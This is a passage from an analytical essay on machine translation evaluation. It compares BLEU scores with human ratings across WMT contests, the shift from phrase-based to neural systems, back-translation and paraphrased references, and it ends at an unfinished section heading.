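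The raters were nearly a thousand workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They scored translations by direct assessment, moving a slider along a 100-point scale. For fluency, they saw only the translation and rated how far they agreed that it was fluent English (or French, German or Spanish). For adequacy, they also saw the reference translation and rated how well the system's translation expressed the reference's meaning. They never saw the original sentence, so they needed to know only one language.

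Crowd workers can earn money by clicking at random, so the researchers included ten deliberately damaged translations in each batch of 100 items. To check fluency ratings they inserted two stray words, and to check adequacy ratings they deleted a run of words, such as four from a sentence of nine to fifteen. They discarded the ratings of every worker who did not reliably score the damaged versions below the originals. That removed 42% of the fluency workers and 48% of the adequacy workers and left about 140,000 of 220,000 ratings. Nearly all the remaining workers were consistent when they rated the same translation again.

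The two winners had still translated different texts. To measure the difference in difficulty, Graham and colleagues ran one current system on both years' tests, added its translations to the pool and attributed any drop in its score to harder material. If B is the score of a year's best system on its own test and C is the score of the fixed system on that test, then

corrected gain = (B2012 − B2007) + (C2007 − C2012)

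For fluency, the best system's score rose 4.5 points, from 53.5 to 58.0. The fixed system's score fell from 64.1 to 58.2, which suggests that the 2012 test lowered scores by 5.9 points. Adding the two gives an adjusted gain of 10.4 points. The table shows the same calculation for adequacy, BLEU and METEOR, another metric based on overlap with the reference. Some figures differ by 0.1 because of rounding.

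| Measure | Best system, 2007 | Best system, 2012 | Fixed system, 2007 test | Fixed system, 2012 test | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 53.5 | 58.0 | 64.1 | 58.2 | 10.4 |
| Adequacy | 54.0 | 56.0 | 65.0 | 56.7 | 10.3 |
| BLEU | 25.6 | 27.7 | 41.5 | 30.0 | 13.5 |
| METEOR | 41.1 | 40.1 | 49.2 | 41.1 | 7.1 |

According to these figures, scores stayed flat because the tests got harder. METEOR even fell by a point while the systems improved. Once corrected for the harder tests, BLEU matches the human ratings fairly well, since both show a large gain. The gains of 13.5 BLEU points and 10 points on the raters' scale are in different units, so the larger number doesn't show that BLEU overstated the improvement. The two measures also agree across languages.

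| Direction | Raw change in BLEU | Corrected BLEU gain | Corrected fluency gain | Corrected adequacy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | −2.7 | 24.6 | 22.1 | 20.6 |
| English to Spanish | +6.2 | 15.7 | 12.4 | 11.8 |
| German to English | +2.7 | 14.5 | 9.6 | 14.3 |
| Spanish to English | −1.6 | 11.3 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| English to French | +4.6 | 11.0 | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| French to English | +2.9 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
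| English to German | +2.6 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 2.9 |

Corrected BLEU puts the seven translation directions in almost the same order as corrected adequacy, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped. Raw BLEU is much less useful. For translation from Czech, the winning system's BLEU score fell by 2.7 points between 2007 and 2012, although raters' uncorrected scores rose by 9.7 points for fluency and 5.7 for adequacy.

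English to German is the exception. The two winners had identical adequacy scores of 58.3, so the whole gain of 2.9 points comes from the correction. For fluency, the correction cancelled the winner's small improvement, because raters found the fixed system's German slightly more fluent on the supposedly harder test. Graham and colleagues point out that a translation can be fluent while getting the meaning wrong, so fluency alone is a poor measure of how hard a test is. But adequacy hardly improved either, while corrected BLEU rose by 7.5.

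BLEU's bias against rule-based systems may explain some of that mismatch. Human judges rated Systran's rule-based German translations best on the editorials in 2006, and rated Systran well again in 2007. If the 2007 winner was a rule-based system, its BLEU score of 14.6 understated its quality, and a statistical successor could score several points higher without being much better. The study compares the best entries of any design, so this possibility also limits what it can show about phrase-based translation.

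### How far to trust the correction

The formula can be rearranged to show what the result depends on:

corrected gain = (C2007 − B2007) − (C2012 − B2012)

On the 2012 test, raters scored the fixed system and the contest winners within a point of each other on both scales. Nearly all of the estimated gain therefore comes from the 2007 test, where the fixed system led the 2007 winners by 10.6 points for fluency and 11.0 for adequacy. If anything gave the fixed system an unfair advantage on the 2007 test, the estimate is too high by the size of that advantage.

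The Czech results suggest that something besides harder test material affected the scores. The fixed system's BLEU score from Czech was 52.3 on the 2007 test and 25.0 on the 2012 test. Graham and colleagues suggest that harder material has a greater effect on language pairs that are already difficult. This could explain a steep fall, but not why the Czech score started so high. On the 2007 test, the system scored higher from Czech than from Spanish (51.2), French (39.4) or German (38.3), but on the 2012 test its Czech score was the lowest of the four. It beat the contest's best Czech system by 27.2 BLEU points on the 2007 test and by 2.6 on the 2012 test.

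A likely explanation, though only an inference, is that the fixed system had trained on some of the 2007 test material. That year's 2,007 test sentences came from editorials that the website Project Syndicate had published in all five languages, so anyone collecting translated text for a later system could have included them. The 2012 translations did not exist until the contest commissioned them, although a system built after the contest could have trained on those too.

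Such an overlap would inflate every corrected gain it affected, point for point. A system does better on a test sentence if it has already seen that sentence and its translation, so C2007 would rise, the drop to 2012 would look steeper, and the extra drop would be counted as progress. The overlap would inflate the human gains as well as the BLEU gains, because raters also give high marks to a translation that partly copies a human one. Corrected BLEU and corrected ratings agree closely, but this supports BLEU less than it appears to, since both rely on the same fixed system.

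The ratings suggest that any copying was partial. On the 2007 test, raters scored the fixed system's translations from Czech at 62.4 for adequacy, about the same as those from German (63.8) and French (61.0), although the BLEU score for Czech was 13 to 14 points higher. A system that reproduced the human translations of many whole sentences should have received a higher adequacy rating. Copying scattered phrases from the reference would raise BLEU considerably but help readers less.

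Leaving out Czech lowers the average gains to 8.4 points for fluency, 8.6 for adequacy and 11.7 for BLEU. But that doesn't remove the problem if the other languages had it too, which is quite possible because the editorials were the same. If half of the fixed system's average drop came from familiar text, the gains over all seven directions would be about 7 points for fluency, 6 for adequacy and 8 for BLEU. Without any correction, the gains in human scores are 4.5 points for fluency and 2.0 for adequacy. The best systems of 2012 probably improved on those of 2007 by clearly more than the difference in raw scores, but the ten-point figure is nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

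Running a system frozen in 2007 on the 2012 test would have measured the improvement directly. The old system would also have been a safer baseline than a current one, because it could not have trained on articles from 2012.

### Edinburgh's scores from 2013 to 2016

The University of Edinburgh entered the WMT contest every year with a phrase-based system and a syntax-based one, which also used the grammatical structure of sentences. *Neural Machine Translation* (Sennrich, 2016) gives BLEU scores for each year's English-to-German versions on the same test, the news articles from the 2013 contest, so differences between years don't come from test difficulty.

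| System | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Syntax-based | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 |
| Neural | – | – | 18.9 (University of Montréal) | 24.7 |

The phrase-based system gained 1.2 BLEU points in three years, or 0.4 a year. Developers could study the 2013 test once the contest was over, so the later scores are more likely to be too high than too low. Between 2007 and 2012, the corrected gain from English to German was 1.5 points a year, or about 1 point with only half the correction. The comparison is rough because it is between the best entries in a contest and one laboratory's systems, but it suggests that phrase-based translation into German had slowed considerably by the time neural systems overtook it.

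Grammar-based methods were still improving. The syntax-based system gained 2.7 BLEU points over the same three years, most of them between 2014 and 2015, and BLEU scores may have understated its quality. Koehn (2015), in *Machine Translation*, reports that judges at the 2014 contest preferred syntax-based to phrase-based translation in 55% of English-to-German comparisons. That year Edinburgh's syntax-based system scored 0.7 points lower than its phrase-based one on the fixed test. Judges also rated phrase-based German lower than its BLEU scores implied. In Sennrich's figures for the 2016 contest, Edinburgh's phrase-based system scored 28.4 BLEU but finished near the bottom of fifteen entries, below a rule-based system from the company PROMT that scored 23.4.

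The plainest suggestions that phrase-based translation had stalled came from people presenting its replacement. In their tutorial *Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Cho and Manning (2016) showed the Edinburgh chart and asked whether phrase-based translation was "mined out". In *Neural Machine Translation*, a talk subtitled "Breaking through the Performance Ceiling", Sennrich (2018) showed the phrase-based and neural scores again but left out the syntax-based ones, which makes progress before 2016 look slower than it was.

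The chart also covers only English to German, the direction in which Graham and colleagues had found the least progress. From German to English, where they had found one of the largest gains in adequacy, Koehn's scores for Edinburgh's phrase-based system rise from 26.8 in 2013 to 28.0 in 2014 and 29.3 in 2015. This two-year gain is twice the three-year gain into German. But the scores may come from a different test each year, so easier articles could account for some or all of the rise.

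## Neural against phrase-based translation in 2015 and 2016

Neural systems overtook phrase-based translation within about two years. BLEU's critics trusted it least for comparing such different kinds of system, but people also ranked, rated or corrected many of the translations from those years, so the scores can be checked.

### Talks translated into German

In 2015 a neural system won the English-to-German part of IWSLT, a yearly speech translation contest, by scoring about five BLEU points more than the best phrase-based entry. That was a very large lead, given that Edinburgh's phrase-based system gained 1.2 points in three years on its own test.

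Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues (2016), in *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality*, measured how much the jump helped professionals who correct machine translations. Five professional translators lightly edited German translations of 600 sentences from TED talks, produced by the neural system and four statistical ones. The researchers then counted the fewest edits that would turn each machine translation into its corrected version. The neural system's output needed 26% fewer edits than the best statistical system's. This count penalizes unexpected but correct wording less than BLEU does, because an editor leaves a good sentence alone even if no reference contains its wording.

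The neural system ordered words substantially better, above all verbs, and made fewer mistakes in word choice and word endings. German puts the verb at the end of many clauses, so translating from English often requires moving it past half a sentence, which phrase-based systems did badly.

BLEU gives little credit for putting a verb in the right place. Suppose a reference translation has twelve different words and ends with a verb. One translation has all the right words but puts the verb third, and another keeps the right order but uses a synonym for the sixth word. The first scores 0.79 and the second 0.73, although a German reader would probably object only to the first.

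### News at WMT 2016

The 2016 WMT contest had many more languages and used two kinds of human evaluation. Judges ranked up to five translations of a sentence at a time, and these rankings determined the official results. The organisers also tried direct assessment, in which crowd workers rated translations for adequacy and fluency.

Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2017), in *A Multifaceted Evaluation of Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation*, compared the best neural entry with the best phrase-based one in nine translation directions. For English to German, they used Edinburgh's syntax-based system, which they counted as phrase-based, as the comparison. In all five directions out of English, the neural entry scored 1.5 to 3.6 BLEU points higher, and the judges also ranked it higher.

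Results for translation into English were less consistent. The table combines Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena's BLEU scores with crowd workers' ratings of the same entries from *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016).

| Into English from | BLEU: phrase-based | BLEU: neural | Adequacy: phrase-based | Adequacy: neural | Fluency: phrase-based | Fluency: neural |
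|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 35.2 | 38.7 | 70.9 | 75.8 | 68.6 | 77.5 |
| Czech | 30.4 | 31.4 | 72.6 | 75.4 | 69.3 | 78.7 |
| Russian | 29.3 | 28.2 | 72.7 | 71.1 | 69.9 | 74.3 |
| Romanian | 35.4 | 34.1 | 71.0 | 71.2 | 65.6 | 71.9 |

BLEU predicted adequacy fairly well, but not fluency. The neural system conveyed clearly more of the meaning from German and Czech, where its BLEU score was higher, and about the same or slightly less from Romanian and Russian, where its score was lower. Raters found the neural English more fluent in all four cases, by 4 to 9 points, including Romanian and Russian. Averaged over the four directions, the neural systems led by 0.5 BLEU points, 1.6 points of adequacy and about 7 points of fluency.

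Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena's automatic error counts fit this pattern. The neural translations had about 12% fewer word-order errors than the phrase-based ones and 8% to 15% fewer wrong word endings. They had only about 1% fewer wrong, missing and added words, which damage the meaning more. The counting program compared each translation with a single reference, so, like BLEU, it will have counted some good synonyms as mistakes.

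Nobody rated fluency in the directions out of English. Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena instead measured how well a language model trained on news could predict each translation, assuming that natural text is easier to predict. By this measure the neural output was more fluent in every direction except English to Finnish, by about 10% on average. The language model was also a neural network and may have given better scores to text from a similar network, but the result agrees with the human ratings where both exist.

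### Long sentences

Early neural systems were weak on long sentences. From English to Finnish, the neural entry scored higher than the phrase-based one on sentences of up to about 40 words and lower on longer ones, using a metric that counts shared runs of characters. Most other translation directions showed a similar trend. Bentivogli and colleagues had also found that the neural advantage shrank as sentences grew, but it never disappeared in their data. They studied talks, which have shorter sentences than news (19 words on average, against 24). The WMT systems also split rare words into pieces, which made long sentences even longer for the network.

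This weakness may account for part of the disagreement about Romanian. Judges placed the neural system clearly above the phrase-based one in the official rankings, but the two were level in the adequacy ratings, and the neural system scored lower on BLEU. The official rankings used no sentence longer than 30 words. The adequacy ratings, collected by direct assessment, had no such limit but counted every sentence equally. BLEU pools its counts over the whole test, so a 45-word sentence, with 42 runs of four words, weighs more than three times as much as a 15-word sentence with 12. The more weight an evaluation gave to long sentences, the worse the neural system did. If that is the explanation, the BLEU result reflects a different mix of sentences rather than an error in scoring them.

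### Counted errors, and a rule-based winner

Translating from English to Croatian is a harder test of grammar, because Croatian nouns and adjectives change their endings with case, number and gender. Klubička and colleagues (2017), in *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation*, had two annotators mark every error in the output of three systems: an ordinary phrase-based system, a "factored" version that also used grammatical information about each word, and a neural system. The first annotator found 317 errors in the ordinary phrase-based output and 178 in the neural output, and the second found 264 and 132. After adjustment for translation length, the neural system made 54% fewer errors than the ordinary system and 42% fewer than the factored one.

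The annotators agreed only moderately about individual errors, but both found far fewer in the neural output, so the direction of the result is reliable. The neural system had no grammatical information, yet it made fewer agreement errors than the system designed to avoid them. It also left out more of the source text than either of the other two systems. Omissions are hard to notice in a fluent sentence unless readers check the original, which is one reason not to trust neural output just because it reads well.

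In 2016, the judges ranked a rule-based system from PROMT first for translation into Russian, ahead of the neural and phrase-based systems. The crowd workers gave it 69.0 for adequacy, compared with 63.2 for Edinburgh's neural system and 58.6 for the best phrase-based one. Bojar and colleagues concluded from the contest's results that automatic scores cannot fairly compare systems of different kinds. Someone who followed only BLEU would have seen neural translation overtake phrase-based translation into Russian but missed that a much older method was still ahead of both.

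### Google's ratings

Google's results, which had the most influence on public opinion, included BLEU scores alongside human ratings. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) describe the system that soon began to replace phrase-based translation in Google Translate. They first tested it on English-to-French news from the 2014 WMT contest. People fluent in both languages saw each English sentence with four translations and rated each translation from 0 to 6. A 2 meant the translation kept some of the meaning but missed significant parts, a 4 meant it kept most of the meaning but might have grammar mistakes, and a 6 meant it was perfect.

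| Translation | BLEU | Average rating (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based (Edinburgh's 2014 entry) | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, with further training on a BLEU-like reward | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human | – | 4.82 |

The human translation led the phrase-based one by 0.95 points, and the neural system made up 0.59 of that:

share of the gap closed = (4.46 − 3.87) / (4.82 − 3.87) = 0.59 / 0.95 = 62%

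As BLEU rose by 3.35 points, the gap in ratings between machine and human translation shrank by about five-eighths. The neural system combined eight separately trained networks and was two years newer than the phrase-based one, so the change of method doesn't account for all of the gain. But these differences affect both the BLEU score and the rating, and don't distort the relation between them.

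The third row comes from an attempt to train directly for the metric. Neural systems normally learn by predicting each word of a human translation, which is not quite the same as producing output with a high BLEU score, so Wu and colleagues added a second training stage. The system produced several translations of a sentence, and a formula similar to BLEU scored each one against the reference. Training then made those with above-average scores more likely. BLEU rose by 0.81 points, while the human rating was effectively unchanged, falling by 0.02. Google left this stage out of the public system because it doubted that the extra points reflected better translation.

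The comparison with Google's own phrase-based service used 500 sentences per language pair, drawn at random from Wikipedia and news sites.

| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% |
| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% |
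| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% |

Google summarized this as a 60% reduction in translation errors, but the figure was calculated from ratings, not from a count of errors. It is the share of the ratings gap between the phrase-based system and human translators that the neural system closed, so it depends heavily on the human score. The neural system gained almost the same number of points when translating into Spanish (0.54) and into Chinese (0.56), but it closed 87% of the gap for Spanish and 58% for Chinese, because human translators into Spanish had a smaller lead over the phrase-based system.

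The scores for human translations are oddly low, between 4.6 and 5.5 on a scale where 6 means perfect. Wu and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous sentences, translators of varying skill, and raters who did not always understand what they were rating. They print one example whose ratings they disagree with. The English is "She was spotted three days later by a dog walker trapped in the quarry". The phrase-based French translation had a grammar mistake and changed the meaning but got a 6, while the human translation got a 5. The neural translation, in which a dog sled spotted her, got a 2.

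People rated fairly simple sentences in isolation, but a human translator's advantages, such as keeping terms consistent and knowing whom a pronoun refers to, show up mostly across several sentences. The human scores may therefore be too low, which would distort the shares more than errors that blurred all the scores equally. If the English-to-French translators deserved a rating just 0.2 higher, the share would drop from 64% to 48%. When the target is a perfect 6 instead of the human score, the neural system removed between 25% and 49% of the shortfall, depending on which of the six directions is measured. That is still a big improvement, and closer to the 26% reduction in editing that Bentivogli and colleagues found.

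### Product titles, patents and online courses

Neural systems did less well in some commercial settings. In *Is Neural Machine Translation the New State of the Art?*, Castilho, Moorkens and colleagues report three cases. In the first, 18 native speakers of German compared translations of English product titles, with a picture of each product. They preferred the phrase-based version 56% of the time, a neural version that also used the picture 25%, and a text-only neural version 19%. The phrase-based system also scored highest on BLEU. The systems had only 24,000 titles to learn from, probably too few for a neural network.

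The second case compared a company's mature system for translating patents into Chinese with a basic neural one. The mature system combined phrase-based translation with hand-written rules and automatic corrections, which gave it an advantage. Two reviewers preferred it in 54% of comparisons and the neural system in 39%. They found that the neural system's main problem was omissions (37%, against 8% for the mature system), while the mature system's was sentence structure (35%, against 10%). The mature system translated 25% of segments without error and the neural one only 2%.

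On automatic metrics, the older system scored higher than the neural one for patent abstracts but lower for titles. The two reviewers, however, preferred the older system for 84% of short sentences. If most of those sentences were titles, the metrics overrated neural translation on titles. Two reviewers are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that a metric's errors can sometimes favor the newer method.

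The third case has the most data. In *Evaluating MT for Massive Open Online Courses*, Castilho, Moorkens and colleagues had professional translators compare translations of course material from English into four languages, correct them and mark the errors.

| Into | BLEU: phrase-based | BLEU: neural | Comparisons won by neural | Reduction in marked errors | Change in editing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
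| German | 41.5 | 61.2 | 79.7% | 27% | −3% |
| Russian | 41.9 | 57.3 | 63.3% | 19% | +1% |
| Greek | 47.0 | 56.6 | 56.5% | 15% | −9% |
| Portuguese | 57.0 | 59.9 | 61.7% | 7% | −4% |

The BLEU gains are very large by the standards of the contests because the references were corrected machine translations. A reference made this way shares much of its wording with the output it came from, so the scores largely measure how much text the translators left unchanged. As one would therefore expect, BLEU ranks the four languages in the same order as the reduction in marked errors does.

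Time matters more to a translation company, and BLEU predicted it poorly. A gain of almost 20 BLEU points saved the German translators two seconds on a segment that had taken them 75. None of the differences in editing time were statistically significant. Translators made fewer changes to the neural text but spent nearly as long on each segment, perhaps because they still had to read everything and because mistakes in fluent text are harder to find.

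The ratings again show better fluency, up 0.2 to 0.3 on a four-point scale, and little change in adequacy, which rose by less than 0.05. The increases are almost identical in all four languages, which suggests that the published averages come from a fitted statistical model and are weak evidence about any one language. Unlike in the news contest, the neural system had a larger advantage on longer sentences. Translators chose its version in 61% of comparisons for sentences of more than 20 words and 53% for shorter ones. A 25-word sentence counts as long here, so this doesn't contradict the problems that Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena found with neural translation above 40 words.

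### Whether BLEU understated the improvement

A BLEU point does not correspond to a fixed amount of improvement in translation. At IWSLT, a gain of about five points from English to German came with 26% fewer edits. In the online-course study, a gain of almost 20 points for the same language pair came with 34% fewer. Comparing 3.35 points with 62% of the way to a human translator therefore doesn't show that BLEU understated neural translation's improvement, unless someone says how many points that improvement should have been worth.

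One possible conversion uses a human ceiling. If a second human translator would score H on Google's English-to-French test, then

share of the BLEU gap closed = (40.35 − 37.0) / (H − 37.0)

This share equals the raters' 62% if H is about 42.4. If H is 50, the share is only 26%, and BLEU understated the gain. If H is 40, the neural system had already passed the human score, and BLEU overstated the gain. If H were 100, the share would be 5%, but a translator would score 100 only by matching the reference word for word. Google did not score a second human translation, so its figures are compatible with any of these answers.

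BLEU differences can also be converted to human ratings using the ratio from the phrase-based years. In the corrected comparison by Graham and colleagues, systems gained 13.5 BLEU points, 10.3 points of adequacy and 10.4 of fluency between 2007 and 2012, or roughly 0.77 rating points for each BLEU point. The 2016 contest used the same kind of rating for translation into English. If the ratio were the same for neural and phrase-based systems, the neural systems should have led in both adequacy and fluency by about 2.7 points from German and 0.8 from Czech, and trailed by about 0.8 from Russian and 1.0 from Romanian.

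The actual leads in adequacy were 4.9, 2.8, −1.6 and 0.2 points. Three were higher than predicted and one was lower, all by about two points or less, so BLEU may have slightly understated the gain in adequacy. The leads in fluency were 8.9, 9.4, 4.4 and 6.3 points, all between 5 and 9 points higher than predicted. Neural translation seems to have produced a large gain in fluency that BLEU barely reflected.

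The conversion rate between BLEU points and rating points is uncertain, because the correction for test difficulty may have been too large. Without the correction, the same systems gained 2.1 BLEU points and 4.5 points of fluency, or about 2.1 rating points for each BLEU point. Even that rate underpredicts fluency in all four directions, though only slightly for German. The conclusion about adequacy is less certain, since different raters and news articles could easily account for a point or two.

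Google's further training shows that BLEU points do not convert to human ratings at a single rate. The switch from phrase-based to neural translation brought 0.18 rating points for each BLEU point. At that rate, the extra 0.81 BLEU points from further training should have raised the rating by about 0.14, but no such gain appeared. Wu and colleagues suggest that 500 sentences may have been too few to detect such a small improvement. They don't report how much the ratings varied, but if the difference between the two ratings of a sentence had a standard deviation of one point, the average over 500 sentences would have a standard error of about 0.045, small enough to detect a gain of 0.14. More probably, the extra BLEU points came from closer matches to the reference that readers did not care about, whereas the earlier points had come with correctly placed verbs and endings that agreed.

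## Improvements that BLEU missed because of how the references were worded

Google's extra training in 2016 raised BLEU without making the translations any better for readers. By contrast, in three sets of experiments between 2017 and 2020, people preferred translations with similar or lower BLEU scores, and each time the wording of the references was at least partly responsible for the mismatch.

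### Two kinds of system trained on the same texts

KantanMT is a company whose customers build translation systems from their own texts. In *Empirical evaluation of NMT and PBSMT quality for large-scale translation production* (2017), its researchers Shterionov, Nagle and colleagues compared phrase-based and neural translation from English into five languages. For each language, they trained one system of each kind on the same legal, medical or technical texts. They limited neural training to four days to fit the company's production schedule. Three native speakers of each language then compared the two systems' translations of 200 sentences, shown in random order.

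| From English into | BLEU: phrase-based | BLEU: neural | Preferred phrase-based | Preferred neural | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 63.27 | 40.55 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Italian | 56.98 | 42.00 | 19% | 56% | 24% |
| Chinese | 45.36 | 39.39 | 24% | 39% | 37% |
| German | 53.08 | 47.53 | 34% | 53% | 13% |
| Spanish | 54.78 | 49.24 | 28% | 62% | 10% |

The phrase-based system had higher BLEU scores in all five languages, but the judges preferred the neural one each time. The journal version, *Human versus automatic quality evaluation of NMT and PBSMT* (Shterionov, Superbo and colleagues, 2018), revised some of the human figures. The neural system's lead in Italian shrank to 41% against 21%, but the judges still preferred it in every language.

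The researchers also looked at the sentences on which all three judges preferred the same system:

share missed = unanimous wins that BLEU scored lower / all unanimous wins

BLEU missed 48% of the cases where judges preferred the neural system and 6% of those where they preferred the phrase-based system (49% and 12% in the journal version). A score that ignored quality and always favoured phrase-based output would have missed 100% and 0%, and a coin toss would have missed half of each. BLEU responded to quality, since it favoured the neural translation far more often when the judges did, but its bias against neural output was large enough to reverse the overall result.

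One of the German examples shows where such a handicap can come from. The English sentence is about a ministry that has to analyse every dossier individually. The neural translation is correct, and all three judges preferred it, but it shares only four words and the full stop with the reference, and no two of them are adjacent in both, so it scored 0. The phrase-based translation has awkward word order but scored 58, or 55.82 in the journal version. It shares a run of ten words with the reference, about the offices of the competent minister for economic affairs and science policy. Counting the full stop as a word, it matches the reference on 11 of 17 single words, 9 of 16 pairs, 8 of 15 triples and 7 of 14 runs of four, and the fourth root of the product of these fractions is 0.558. The English mentions no offices, so the phrase-based system can only have got them from its training texts.

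Those texts were translation memories, databases of earlier translations that translators reuse, and the test sentences came from the same databases. The researchers removed duplicates, but official documents repeat long stock phrases in otherwise different sentences. A phrase-based system can copy stored sequences of up to about seven words, while a neural system generates the whole sentence from scratch. This probably explains why the phrase-based scores are so high, between 45 and 63, when the best phrase-based entries at WMT 2016 scored 29 to 35 on news translated into English. Systran's low scores on parliamentary text had a similar cause. A customer who wants the established legal wording might even prefer the translation with the higher BLEU score.

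Other reasons for caution are that the company was selling neural translation by then, the judges were translation students, and the sample was only 200 sentences. The phrase-based systems also lacked the extra target-language text that developers normally give them. Agreement between judges was substantial for Japanese and Chinese but weaker for the European languages. Still, each of the fifteen judges chose the neural translation more often than the phrase-based one, so the direction of the result is hard to doubt.

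Shterionov and colleagues later timed translators as they corrected the output. The translators corrected neural text faster in German (2,368 words an hour, against 1,663), Italian and Japanese, slower in Chinese, and at about the same speed in Spanish. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each system was timed only on sentences where it had won or tied.

### Back-translation and the style of translated text

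The second case compares only neural systems, so the difference between phrase-based and neural translation does not affect the comparison. Back-translation is a way to train on text that nobody has translated. To improve a system that translates English into German, developers machine-translate German news articles into English and add the pairs to the training data, with the machine's English as the input and the journalists' German as the output. The machine's mistakes are therefore all in the input, and the system is trained to produce German written by people. Facebook's entry at WMT 2018 used 226 million German sentences in this way. It ranked first in the human evaluation but sixth by BLEU.

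Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, looked for the reason. In WMT's English-to-German tests up to 2018, half the sentences were originally written in English, and the reference was a translator's German version. The other half were originally written in German, so the English that the system had to translate was itself a translation, and the reference was the original German. On each half, the researchers compared systems trained with and without back-translation. Professional translators who could see the source sentence rated the output, and the table gives the change in their ratings in standard deviations.

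| Direction | English- or other source-language originals: BLEU | The same: human rating | Reversed half: BLEU against original text | Reversed half: BLEU against translated text | Reversed half: human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | −1.4 | +0.13 | +7.6 | +2.3 | +0.11 |
| German to English | −1.7 | +0.10 | +5.7 | −2.4 | +0.07 |
| English to Russian | +0.6 | +0.31 | +10.1 | +0.9 | +0.10 |
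| Russian to English | −2.6 | +0.25 | +8.5 | −5.7 | +0.09 |

The translators preferred back-translation on both halves in every translation direction. BLEU rose sharply on the reversed half and barely changed on the other, although human ratings rose at least as much on the other half as on the reversed one.

Edunov and colleagues attribute BLEU's failure to register improvements from back-translation to the style of the references. Human translators tend to keep the word order of the source and choose simple, standard wording, a style that linguists call translationese. Back-translation makes a system's output more like text that was not translated. This raises the BLEU score when the reference was originally written in German, but not when it was produced by a translator.

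The fourth column of figures is the best evidence for this account. The researchers had professionals translate the English inputs of the reversed half back into German, then used these translations as references in place of the originals. The systems' output and its human ratings stayed the same, yet most of the gain in BLEU disappeared. The German-to-English system without back-translation scores an oddly high 63.6 against the new references, so some translators may have started from machine output, which would have biased the comparison. But the gain shrank by at least five points in all four directions, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

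A rival explanation was that back-translation helps only when the input is itself a translation, and therefore simpler. To test this, the researchers had the references of the first half translated back into the source language and fed the results to both systems. Scores rose by about the same amount with and without back-translation (from 33.7 to 39.7 and from 32.3 to 39.2 BLEU for English to German), so easier input cannot explain the difference.

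They also trained a language model on each system's German output and measured its perplexity on other German text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words at each step, so a lower figure means the text is more like the model's training data. On translated German, the two models had similar perplexities of 37.2 and 36.8. On original German, perplexity was 82.2 for the model trained on output from the system without back-translation and 57.4 for the model trained on output from the system with it. In 100 German comparisons, native speakers who saw only the translations judged the back-translation output more fluent 50 times and the other output more fluent 33 times.

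In 2019 WMT dropped the half of its test sets whose input was itself a translation, because translated input makes a test too easy. This made sense for human evaluation, but it left BLEU with only translated references. It also changed what counted as progress for anyone following the scores over time. Back-translation into German adds about three BLEU points on a test that mixes both halves, but the same improvement looks like a small loss on the new kind of test.

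### Paraphrased references

If the style of the references is the problem, rewriting them should help. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) tried this at Google with the WMT 2019 English-to-German test, in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*. They asked linguists to paraphrase each reference as much as possible without changing its meaning, by using synonyms, starting the sentence at a different point and altering its structure. For example, a headline about St Martin's bells falling silent as Harlem's churches struggle became a German headline about the churches' problems silencing the bells. They had first tried a milder instruction on 100 sentences, but it produced too few changes to matter.

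BLEU scores fell sharply. Facebook's entry, which the judges had again ranked first, dropped from 43.6 to 15.1. But BLEU's ranking of the systems matched the judges' ranking more closely, especially near the top.

| WMT 2019 entry, in the judges' order | BLEU, ordinary reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 43.6 | 15.1 |
| Microsoft, sentence and document levels combined | 44.8 | 14.9 |
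| Microsoft, document-level | 44.8 | 14.9 |
| MSRA | 46.0 | 14.2 |
| UCAM | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| NEU | 44.6 | 14.0 |
| MLLP | 42.4 | 13.3 |

These seven entries form 21 pairs. With the ordinary reference, BLEU puts eight pairs in the wrong order and ties one, but with the paraphrased reference it gets none wrong and ties two. Several of the differences are only 0.2 points, and the judges hardly separated the fourth, fifth and sixth entries, so the absence of wrongly ordered pairs is partly luck.

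The improvement is smaller across all 22 entries. Freitag and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau rose from 0.72 to 0.79, meaning the number of misordered pairs fell from about 32 to about 24 out of 231. Any reasonable score ranks the best systems above the worst, so most pairs were easy to order correctly. On the 2018 test, tau rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

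Paraphrasing the reference also changed which phrases matched. With the ordinary reference, the four-token sequence that Facebook's entry matched most often was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which it matched 28 times. With the paraphrased reference, the most frequent matches were names and facts, such as the magnitude of an earthquake. Paraphrasing removed common phrases that had been inflating the score of any system that kept the source's sentence structure.

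In a separate test, human raters gave a system trained only on translated text 84.5 out of 100. Two systems that produce more natural output scored higher. One that used back-translation got 87.8, and one that used a second network to rewrite the first network's translations got 86.1. With the ordinary reference, the three systems' BLEU scores were 39.4, 37.9 and 34.6, which put the worst system first. With paraphrased references, the scores were 12.5, 12.9 and 12.7, which put the systems in the same order as the human raters did, but by a thin margin.

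### What developers lose by following the ordinary score

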